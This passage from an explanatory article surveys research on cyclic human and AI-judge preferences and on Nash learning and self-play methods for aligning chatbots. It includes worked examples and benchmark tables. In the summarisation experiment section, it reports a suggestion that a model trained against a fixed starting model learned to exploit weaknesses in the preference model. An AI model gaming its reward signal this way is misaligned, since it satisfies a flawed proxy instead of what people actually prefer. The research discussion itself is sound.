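With arrows of length 1 in one plane and no further scaling, the cyclic part lies between −1 and 1. If D scores 2 points higher than each of the others, the log odds that D is preferred to any one of them are at least 1, regardless of the preferences among A, B and C. The hybrid is itself a general preference model with one extra plane, in which each answer's arrow is (score, 1).

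The idea resembles Xing's division of the Arena votes into scores and a cyclic remainder, but here the cyclic part is free of any ranking only if the arrows average to zero over all answers. Otherwise, some answers do better than average in that part. In one of the trained models, Huang and colleagues found an average arrow of (0.13, −0.51), far from zero for arrows of length 1. They acknowledge that the cyclic part may therefore capture some of the ranking. The size of the cyclic part in a trained model thus doesn't measure how cyclic the preferences are.

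Their first test again used cycles built from UltraFeedback, now with a fourth answer that beats the other three on every chosen criterion. Half of the six pairs involve this answer. A plain score could get at most five of the six pairs right, or 83%. Models first learned to pick the fourth answer, which raised their accuracy from 50% to about 75%, and then learned the cycle, but the general preference model with two numbers per answer failed at this second step. The hybrid learned to pick the fourth answer faster than the general preference model with four numbers per answer and reached a higher final accuracy.

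On data that nobody had arranged into cycles, the differences were small. RewardBench 2 asks a model to pick the best of four answers.

| Model | Gemma 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| General preference model, better of two versions | 56.4% | 70.1% |
| Hybrid, better of two versions | 57.6% | 71.0% |

For the larger model, dropping the single score brought no gain, and adding a cyclic part to the score brought a gain of less than a point. Changing other details of the hybrid, such as whether the arrows must have length 1, moved the average by between −1.1 and +0.6 points, so a one-point difference is weak evidence for any particular design.

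Huang and colleagues emphasize a category of questions with several equally correct answers, where the larger hybrid scored 74.5% and both alternatives scored 73.5%. All the published scores in this category are multiples of 1/102, so the hybrid seems to have got one more question right than either alternative.

They also trained a chatbot, Llama 3.1 8B, with each preference model, using a method that rewards an answer for its average win rate against other sampled answers. For the hybrid they tried a schedule that emphasises the score at first and brings in the cyclic part gradually. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval after three rounds, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge:

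| Source of the training signal | Built on Gemma 2B | Built on Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 40.1% | 40.6% |
| General preference model | 40.3% | 41.1% |
| Hybrid, constant weights | 43.0% | 40.6% |
| Hybrid, score emphasised first | 44.8% | 41.9% |

The last row has the best results, but its method relied mainly on a single score. In round t, the score has a weight of 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic part a weight of 1 − 1/√t. The first round therefore doubles the score and ignores the cyclic part. By the third and last round, the weights are 1.58 and 0.42. Reversing this schedule, so that the first round used only the cyclic part, lowered the final win rate with the larger preference model from 41.9% to 38.7%.

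Results on other benchmarks were mixed. With the small preference model, the scheduled hybrid scored highest on MT-Bench and on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts. With the larger one, it scored highest on Arena-Hard by only 0.1 points over the constant-weight hybrid, and its MT-Bench score of 7.86 was lower than the scores of both Bradley–Terry (7.99) and the chatbot before training (8.07).

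### Whether AI judges produce cycles on their own

Developers increasingly use language models to label comparisons, so cycles could also enter the data without anyone constructing them. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) looked for such cycles in AlpacaEval. They had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo compare answers from three chatbots to the same instructions, and counted the instructions on which each judge's preferences were not transitive.

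GPT-4-Turbo's judgments formed a cycle on 4.0% of instructions when the three chatbots differed clearly in ability, and on 8.5% when they were closely matched. GPT-3.5-Turbo's judgments formed a cycle on 21% to 23% of instructions, however large the differences in ability were. Tossing a coin for each of the three pairs would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo was not far from guessing.

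Position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears, explains part of this. Xu and colleagues had the judge compare each pair in both orders and averaged the results. If a judge always favours the first answer, the two verdicts nearly cancel, and small fluctuations determine which answer wins. On more than 96% of instructions, GPT-3.5-Turbo reversed its verdict on at least one of the three pairs when the order changed.

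GPT-4-Turbo also produced some cycles on instructions where its verdict on each of the three pairs was the same whichever answer came first. Xu and colleagues conclude that position bias is not the only cause, and suggest that the judge may apply criteria that work like rock-paper-scissors when answers are similar in quality. These cycles are more likely to be stable than the others, but the judge could still have made the same error in both orders, and Xu and colleagues do not identify which criteria it used.

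Changing the judges' instructions affected the number of cycles in unexpected ways. Giving them a checklist slightly reduced the number, even though comparing options feature by feature can lead people to form cyclic preferences. Asking them to reason step by step reduced position bias but produced more cycles, and letting them declare a tie also produced more cycles.

Averaging removed the cycles. Xu and colleagues compared 20 chatbots with each other and found no cycle in the overall win rates among the 1,140 triples. The win rates still departed from the Bradley–Terry model, though less severely than a cycle would, as the Arena votes also do. For example, GPT-4-Turbo rated its own answers and GPT-4o's equally good on average, and preferred GPT-4o's to those of Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. Bradley–Terry then predicts that it would also prefer its own answers to those of Claude 3 Opus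 68% of the time, but it did so 72% of the time.

This kind of misfit can still affect the ranking on a leaderboard that compares every chatbot with one fixed opponent. Only 20% of the chatbots kept the same rank regardless of which of the 20 was the opponent. Xu and colleagues instead compared all the pairs and fitted Bradley–Terry scores to the results, which brought the ranking closer to Chatbot Arena's ranking from human votes. A single score was useful here even though the individual judgments sometimes formed cycles.

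Newer judges still produce cycles, but much less often than guessing would. In *Voting with the Graph*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had several language models compare all six pairs among four answers to each RewardBench 2 prompt. The models produced cycles on between 5% and 9% of prompts, including 5.0% for GPT-5.2 and 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Coin tosses would produce a cycle on 62.5% of prompts. A judge that always recognised the one correct answer and guessed between the three wrong ones, which is a fairer comparison, would produce a cycle on 25%.

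These percentages count prompts with at least one cycle among four answers, while those for GPT-4-Turbo are based on three answers, so the two are not directly comparable. Four answers form four triples, at most two of which can be cyclic. Leaving ties aside, 5% to 9% of prompts therefore corresponds to 1.3% to 4.5% of triples.

An average over triples can also hide where the cycles are. Suppose a judge compares ten answers to each of 100 prompts, and 2% of all triples are cyclic. Each prompt has 120 triples, so 240 are cyclic in total. They could be spread evenly, at two or three per prompt, or ten prompts could have 24 each and the other 90 none. In the second case, a score would work perfectly for 90 prompts and badly for ten, and a developer would need the rate for each prompt to notice.

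Liu and colleagues treat the cycles as noise. They assume that the answers have a true ranking and that the judge makes independent random errors. Under those assumptions, every cycle contains at least one error. They concede that some cycles could be genuine when answers excel in different ways, and that their method would then discard valid preferences.

The cycle rate also depends on the judge's prompt. Across four prompts for the same judge, Qwen3-32B, it ranged from 2.3% to 6.7%. The prompt with the fewest cycles also had the lowest accuracy, 76.8% compared with 85.7% for the prompt with the most. Liu and colleagues explain that a cautious prompt leads to more ties, and a tie cannot be part of a cycle as they define it. A low rate may therefore mean only that the judge avoided the hard comparisons.

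Their remedy is the opposite of a general preference model. They look for a ranking that agrees with as many of the judge's verdicts as possible, discard the verdicts that contradict it, and train on the rest. A chatbot trained this way scored 52.9% on Arena-Hard, compared with 51.6% for one trained on all the verdicts. The results varied by about one point between repeated runs, so the benefit is uncertain. Using the Hodge decomposition to turn the verdicts into scores, which drops the cyclic remainder, gave 52.5%. If the cycles contained much useful information about the answers, discarding them should have made the chatbot worse, and there is no sign that it did. However, the evaluation relied on another AI judge, GPT-4.1, whose preferences may differ from people's.

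Repeating the comparisons, as Birnbaum did with gambles, would test the assumption of random error more directly. Repeated labels from an AI judge are cheap, and the judge keeps no memory of its earlier answers. Because a model can reproduce the same output when given the same input, researchers would need to change the order of the answers or reword the instructions each time. A cycle that kept recurring in the same direction would need an explanation other than random error, such as a judge that compares one pair on honesty and the next on helpfulness.

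## Nash learning from human feedback: replacing the best answer with an unbeaten mixture

A general preference model can predict that people choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, but these predictions do not determine which of the three answers a chatbot should give. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) propose a solution that does not use scores. They treat training as a game between two policies, in which a policy wins if a person prefers its answer, and look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. If every answer loses to some other answer, this policy must be a mixture that gives different answers with fixed probabilities.

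### The game

The developer first trains a general preference model. Write P(π over π′) for the chance that a person prefers an answer from policy π to an answer from policy π′. The developer then looks for the policy π that does best against its worst-case opponent π′, where the result of a game is

P(π over π′) − β × KL(π) + β × KL(π′).

KL(π) is the KL divergence of π from the starting model, and β again sets the strength of the drift penalty.

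The same penalty applies to the opponent, so any policy scores exactly 50% against a copy of itself. No policy can therefore guarantee more than 50%. The minimax theorem, first proved by John von Neumann in 1928, implies that some policy guarantees 50%. If both players use that policy, neither can do better by switching alone, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. Without the drift penalty, the unbeaten policy is also called the von Neumann winner.

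### A worked example

Suppose people choose A over B 90% of the time, B over C 60% of the time, and C over A 70% of the time. The unbeaten mixture gives A with probability 1/7, B with probability 2/7 and C with probability 4/7. The table shows how often each answer wins against this mixture.

| Answer | Against A (1/7) | Against B (2/7) | Against C (4/7) | Against the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
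| A | 50% | 90% | 30% | 50% |
| B | 10% | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| C | 70% | 40% | 50% | 50% |

Every other policy is some mixture of these three answers, so it also wins exactly half the time.

We can find the probabilities from how far each rate lies from 50%. A's rate is 40 points above 50% against B and 20 points below it against C, so for A to break even, the mixture must contain C twice as often as B. B's rate is 10 points above 50% against C and 40 points below it against A, so for B to break even, the mixture must contain C four times as often as A.

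If the data contain each pair equally often, a scalar reward model fitted with Bradley–Terry would rank A first, even though the unbeaten mixture gives A least often. A's average win rate is 60%, compared with 55% for C and 35% for B. Without a drift penalty, training on this reward would make the chatbot always give A, and a policy that always gave C would beat it 70% of the time.

But this mixture doesn't beat any other policy either. It draws even with a policy that always gives B, the answer with the worst average. A policy that always gives A would win 57% of the time against an opponent that picks one of the three answers at random. The mixture is the better choice only if the developer cares about the worst-case opponent.

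The drift penalty pulls the solution towards the starting model. If the three answers start out equally likely and β is 0.1, the equilibrium gives A 28% of the time, B 20% and C 52%. With β at 0.01, the figures are 15%, 27% and 58%, close to the unbeaten mixture. Munos and colleagues prove that there is exactly one equilibrium for any positive β. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies it as a quantal response equilibrium, an economic concept in which players favour better options without always choosing the best one. This equilibrium is unbeaten only when the penalty is counted, since in plain win rates, always giving C beats the β = 0.1 mixture about 54% of the time.

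### When the solution is a single answer

Without a drift penalty, if one answer beats every other answer by a majority, the only unbeaten policy is to give that answer every time. This holds even if its majorities are small and the other answers form a cycle. If a fourth answer D beat A, B and C 51% of the time each, the solution would change from the mixture to D alone. In the earlier example with five people and three colours, blue is the solution because it wins both its majority votes, whereas Bradley–Terry scores put red first.

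Liu and colleagues prove that, when no two answers tie, the solution is random exactly when no answer beats all the others, and that in that case it mixes at least three answers. A mixture of only two would lose to a policy that always gave the winner of the pair. That policy would draw when the mixture gave the same answer and win more often than not when it gave the other.

They also prove that, as the number of answers grows, it becomes rare for one to beat all the others. With three annotators, the chance of this shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n for n answers, so a hundred times as many answers make it about ten times less likely. Like their theorem on cycles, this result uses the Luce model, in which the failure comes from having few annotators rather than from lasting disagreement.

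### How Nash-MD finds the mixture

Munos and colleagues propose the training algorithm Nash-MD. "MD" stands for mirror descent, a standard optimisation method for probabilities. Each round has three steps, with η as the step size.

1. Build an opponent by blending the current policy with the starting model. The opponent's probability for an answer is proportional to (current probability)^(1 − ηβ) × (starting probability)^(ηβ).
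2. Calculate the chance that a person prefers each answer to an answer from this opponent.
3. Multiply the opponent's probability for each answer by e^(η × that chance), then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. This is the new policy.

Suppose the three answers in the worked example start equally likely and η is 1. A wins 57% of the time against the first opponent, C wins 53% and B wins 40%, so the first round moves the policy to 36% A, 34% C and 30% B. As A becomes more common, C wins more often, and the policy starts to shift towards C.

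Without the blending in step 1, the policy could cycle, repeatedly shifting toward whichever answer beats the one it currently favours. Blending in the starting model damps this cycling because the starting model stays fixed. Munos and colleagues prove that after T rounds with suitable step sizes, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the current policy is at most 8/(β²(T + 1)). This bound applies to the latest policy, whereas many older algorithms guarantee only that the average of all past policies approaches the equilibrium. Using that average can mean storing many versions of a large language model, which takes a lot of space.

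The proof assumes that the developer can list every answer with its probability, which is impossible for text. The version for language models therefore works with samples. It draws a prompt, generates one answer from the current policy and one from the opponent, and uses the preference model to estimate how likely a person is to prefer the first. If that probability, adjusted for drift, is above 50%, training makes the first answer more likely; otherwise it makes it less likely. The opponent is also an approximation, because the algorithm blends its two component models one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

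### The summarisation experiment

Munos and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a preference model and a Bradley–Terry reward model of the same size, about 3 billion parameters, on 92,820 human comparisons. The preference model predicted human choices in the test set slightly better, with peak accuracy of about 78% versus 76%. They then trained a smaller language model in several ways, each time from the same starting model and for 10,000 steps. PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, judged 2,000 pairs of summaries for each comparison between models, which gives a margin of error of at most 2.3 points.

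The table shows how the results depended on the starting model's weight in the opponent.

| Starting model's weight in the opponent | Win rate against the starting model | Win rate against the RLHF baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (pure self-play) | 98.3% | 48.9% |
| 12.5% | 98.2% | 59.8% |
| 25% | 98.9% | 51.9% |
| 37.5% | 98.7% | 56.1% |
| 50% | 98.5% | 50.1% |
| 62.5% | 98.2% | 43.6% |
| 75% | 96.5% | 28.4% |
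| 100% (fixed opponent) | 94.3% | 14.8% |

The model trained only against the starting model did worst, even at beating that model. Munos and colleagues suggest that it learned to exploit weaknesses in the preference model. Another variant, which played against an average of its own past parameters, at best roughly matched the RLHF baseline.

Zeng and colleagues cite the 59.8% win rate in their 2026 review, but it is the best result among twelve Nash-trained models. As the weight increases, the win rate falls from 59.8% to 51.9% and then rises to 56.1%, which suggests that some of the variation comes from chance differences between training runs. Munos and colleagues write that they did not aim to show that one method is superior, and that the two kinds of model make a fair comparison difficult.

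The results also depended on the judge. Pure self-play beat the RLHF baseline 74% of the time when scored by the training objective, which includes the drift penalty, and 49% of the time when judged by PaLM 2.

The experiment is also weak evidence about cycles. Munos and colleagues did not report whether the human comparisons contained any, and the advantage could come from a more accurate preference model. PaLM 2's judgments contain a cycle among whole models. It chose the RLHF baseline over pure self-play 51.1% of the time, pure self-play over the model with a 50% weight 50.1% of the time, and that model over the RLHF baseline 50.1% of the time. All three margins are smaller than the sampling error. The model with a 12.5% weight beat all thirteen other models in the comparison, so a developer choosing among them would not need a mixture.

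### Self-play and later algorithms

*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) shows that training needs only one policy. The game is symmetric, so two players who start with the same policy and learn in the same way always make the same changes. The paper's method, self-play preference optimization (SPO), samples several outputs from one policy, compares them with each other, and rewards each output by the share of comparisons it wins. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can then use these rewards.

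They tested SPO on small choice problems and simulated robots, not on language models. In one test, three groups, each with consistent rankings, together produced a cycle among three options. SPO came very close to the exact unbeaten mixture for a range of group sizes, while training with a reward model usually settled on one option. In another test, a simulated four-legged robot chose where to go on a flat surface, and every direction lost to the directions just ahead of it. As training progressed, the robot's final positions traced full circles around the centre. The average over training was close to the intended mixture, but the policy at any one time may not have been, which is a problem for a developer who releases only the latest version of a model.

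When Swamy and colleagues reversed some of the preference labels at random, SPO matched the reward model on some robot tasks and did noticeably worse on others. They explain that a reward model averages out noisy labels, whereas SPO used each label directly. A learned preference model might also average out the noise, but they did not test one.

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, developed a similar method for language models, SPPO. In each round, the current model writes several answers to a prompt and a preference model estimates each answer's win rate against the others. Training then aims for

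ln(new probability / old probability) = η × (win rate − 1/2).

When η is 1, an answer that wins 70% of the time becomes 1.22 times as likely. Direct preference optimization, by contrast, only widens the gap between a chosen and a rejected answer, which it can do without making the chosen answer more likely.

SPPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 28.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0 with Mistral 7B and 38.8% with Llama 3 8B, using about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback and a preference model with only 0.4 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues report a gain of more than 11 points over the starting models. However, when Huang and colleagues used SPPO to train chatbots with different preference models, Bradley–Terry did almost as well as the general preference model. This suggests that most of the gain comes from repeatedly training a model on comparisons of its own answers, which also works with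 scalar scores.

Direct Nash Optimization, another method from 2024, trains a model to match the difference between two answers' win rates. According to Wu and colleagues, its experiments used repeated rounds of direct preference optimization, with pairs chosen by the numerical scores GPT-4 gave the answers. Pairs chosen this way contain no cycles, so the experiments could not test how the method handles cycles. Wu and colleagues also describe IPO-MD, which trains on pairs of answers that the model generates from a blend of policies, as Nash-MD does.

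Work in 2026 has focused on stability and on finding better answers to compare. *S-SPPO* (2026) reports that ordinary self-play often collapses quickly, and adds a calibration step to prevent this. It reached 41.0% on AlpacaEval 2.0 with Llama 3 8B, about 2 points more than SPPO. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) makes the policy explore answers it would otherwise rarely generate, and doesn't use a separate preference model. Other methods use more than two players or let one player respond to the other's move.

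These experiments used research language models with at most 8 billion parameters, so the benchmark results are not evidence of how Nash training performs in a widely used assistant.

### A difference that remains when Bradley–Terry holds

Munos and colleagues argue that maximising reward and maximising the chance of winning can lead to different policies even when Bradley–Terry scores explain every choice. Their example has three answers, here called X, Y and Z, with scores of 0, 2.20 and 0.69. People choose Y over X 90% of the time, Y over Z 82% of the time, and Z over X 67% of the time. If the developer can choose any policy, both methods always give Y.

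Now suppose the policy must give X exactly twice as often as Y. A policy that gives X two thirds of the time and Y one third has an average score of 0.73, above Z's 0.69. But people prefer Z to its answers 50.7% of the time (2/3 × 67% + 1/3 × 18%). Reward maximisation therefore selects the mixture, while Nash learning selects the policy that always gives Z.

The two methods disagree because a high score can raise an average by any amount, but no answer can win more than 100% of the time. Y's score is more than three times Z's, yet Y beats X only 90% of the time, compared with 67% for Z. A strong drift penalty can have a similar effect to the restriction on X and Y, because it holds their ratio close to that of the starting model.

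Cycles do not cause this difference. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) shows that it disappears if the game uses log odds instead of win rates as payoffs. Under Bradley–Terry, the log odds are a difference between two scores, so the opponent's score does not affect which answer is best. The equilibrium is then exactly the policy RLHF would produce with the same drift penalty.

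The better payoff depends on what score gaps mean. If a large gap reflects a large benefit to the reader, averaging the scores makes sense. If a large gap only means that the better answer is easy to recognise, the average gives too much weight to obvious differences.

Another argument for Nash learning applies only when the Bradley–Terry model is false. Munos and colleagues prove that the best-fitting scores then depend on which answers the developer compared. An ideal preference model learns the same choice rate for a pair however often the pair appears, so a developer could keep using it as the policy changes. With limited data, though, a real preference model predicts less reliably for kinds of answers it has rarely seen.

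### Cycles that come from error

Nash learning responds to a cycle in the same way whatever caused it. Suppose C in the worked example has a serious error that most readers miss when they compare it with A, and careful readers would choose A over C 60% of the time instead of 30%. With careful readers' labels, A would beat both other answers, and the Nash solution would be to give A every time. But a chatbot trained on the careless labels would give A one time in seven and the faulty answer four times in seven. Bradley–Terry scores fitted to those careless labels would still rank A first.

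In Xing's example of uneven attention, averaging causes Bradley–Terry to wrongly rank B first, while Nash learning would always give A. Nash learning is therefore more robust than Bradley–Terry when errors change only the size of majorities, but it can be less robust when errors reverse a majority.

Random slips are not a serious problem for the mixture if they affect every pair equally. If people press the wrong button 10% of the time on every pair, the rates in the worked example become 82%, 58% and 66%. Each rate is 20% closer to 50%, so the unbeaten mixture is still 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7.

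A drawback of this property is that the mixture does not depend on how strong a cycle is. Rates of 54%, 51% and 52% would also produce probabilities of 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, and with a few hundred labels per pair, sampling error alone could create such a cycle. The drift penalty helps because it keeps the policy close to the starting model when β is large compared with the margins. Koriyama and Liang prove that with this penalty, a small error in the estimated preferences changes the equilibrium by at most a fixed multiple of that error, although the multiple can be large when the penalty is weak.

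The method also relies on the preference model's predicted chances of A beating B and of B beating A adding up to 100%. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) finds that several preference models in use do not guarantee this. Without a condition of this kind, training may favour answers outside the Smith set, the smallest group of answers that each beat every answer outside the group. Vector-based preference models meet the condition by design.

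### Even matches and moral conflicts

If annotators choose at random between a frank answer A and an encouraging answer B because they cannot rank them, the preference model learns that each is preferred 50% of the time, as it would for two equally good answers. Every mixture of A and B is then unbeaten, so the drift penalty keeps the two answers in the same proportions as in the starting model. Those proportions come from earlier training and need not reflect the merits of either answer.

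Suppose the developer adds A+, a copy of A with a misspelled name corrected, and people still split evenly between it and B. Training then sensibly drops A, and every mixture of A+ and B is unbeaten. But if people choose A+ over B 51% of the time, the only unbeaten policy is to give A+ every time, and if they choose it 49% of the time, no unbeaten policy ever gives A+. The drift penalty softens this jump, but only slightly if β is small. With the β of 0.008 from the summarisation experiment and two answers that start out equally likely, a 51% majority gives the winner a probability of 78%. With a 60% majority, the other answer's probability falls to about 1 in 270,000.

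This limits a main claim for the method, that it preserves minority preferences. Liu and colleagues argue that giving only one answer suppresses minority views, especially when a prompt asks for an opinion rather than a fact. Swamy and colleagues add that a mixture avoids consistently dissatisfying a large part of the population. Both arguments apply when majority preferences form a cycle and no answer beats all the others. If 60% of people prefer one answer to every alternative, Nash learning favours that answer as strongly as reward maximisation can.

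Munos and colleagues illustrate the claim with three groups of nearly equal size whose combined preferences form a cycle. If the groups make up 31.3%, 34.3% and 34.3% of the population, one answer has the highest Bradley–Terry score, and maximising reward without a drift penalty would give that answer every time. A slight change in the group sizes would put a different answer first. In both cases, the Nash mixture gives each answer a probability close to one third. However, this contrast depends on a weak drift penalty. The fitted scores differ by at most 0.04, so with β at 1, RLHF would also give the three answers almost equal probabilities.

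A random answer may serve each person badly even when the majorities form a cycle. For Ann, Ben and Cara, whose rankings produce a cycle, the unbeaten mixture gives each answer a third of the time, so each person gets their favourite a third of the time and their least favourite just as often. A chatbot with access to each person's priorities could always give them their favourite. The mixture's probabilities also need not match the share of people who hold each view. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* proves that no game of this general type with a smooth payoff can match people's preferences exactly.

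A mixture is also a problem for moral questions, because a person who asks whether to report a friend's tax fraud could be told on Monday to report it and on Tuesday to keep quiet, even though her situation hadn't changed. We normally expect moral advice to rest on reasons that would still apply in the same circumstances, and a probability calculated from vote margins is not such a reason.

Defenders can reply that chatbots already choose their words partly at random, and that always siding with one group is not obviously fairer. They can also point out that the model need not choose between conflicting verdicts. A fourth answer might set out the considerations on both sides and ask what matters most to the user. If people prefer it to each of the verdicts, Nash learning will give it every time. But this works only if the model writes such an answer during training and annotators reward it.

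### A Markov chain instead of a game

Koriyama and Liang criticise the Nash objective for being pessimistic. It prepares for the worst possible opponent, although nobody is trying to beat the chatbot. They propose a method based on a Markov chain, a process in which each step depends only on the current state. Starting from an answer x, it picks the next answer y with a probability proportional to

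(starting probability of y) × e^U(x, y),

where U(x, y) measures how strongly people prefer y to x. Repeating this step many times leads to a stable set of probabilities, which becomes the new policy.

The table applies three methods to the worked example, all using log odds as the measure of preference, equal starting probabilities and a β of 1. The scalar score is each answer's average log odds against the three answers.

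| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF with a scalar score | 48% | 17% | 35% |
| Nash equilibrium | 37% | 19% | 45% |
| Markov chain | 36% | 24% | 40% |

The methods differ noticeably because this cycle is strong. If the log odds are exactly differences between scores, all three produce the same policy, and the chain reaches it in one step. Koriyama and Liang prove that when the cyclic part is small, the Nash and Markov policies both approximately equal the RLHF policy plus the same small correction. A simulation with 20 answers agreed closely with this prediction. They also show that the first round of either method approximately reproduces RLHF and the second adds most of the correction.

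This result matters because Xing found only a small cyclic component in Chatbot Arena votes. If preferences between individual answers are also only slightly cyclic, replacing RLHF with either method would change little, at least when all three methods use log odds and a moderate drift penalty. A few prompts could still have strong cycles even if the average is small.

Koriyama and Liang see another advantage in the chain: a dissatisfied user could ask it to improve on the current answer. In their example, three annotators' rankings form a cycle. If the chatbot keeps sampling from the Nash mixture, which gives each answer a third of the time, an annotator needs three attempts on average to get her favourite. If it instead moves each time to the answer that most people prefer to the current one, she needs two. But showing the three answers in random order without repeats would also take two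 attempts on average, so the improvement in this example doesn't require information about preferences.

Koriyama and Liang have not yet tried the method on a language model. To do so, they would need an efficient way to generate a new answer from the prompt and the previous answer, with the probabilities the formula requires.
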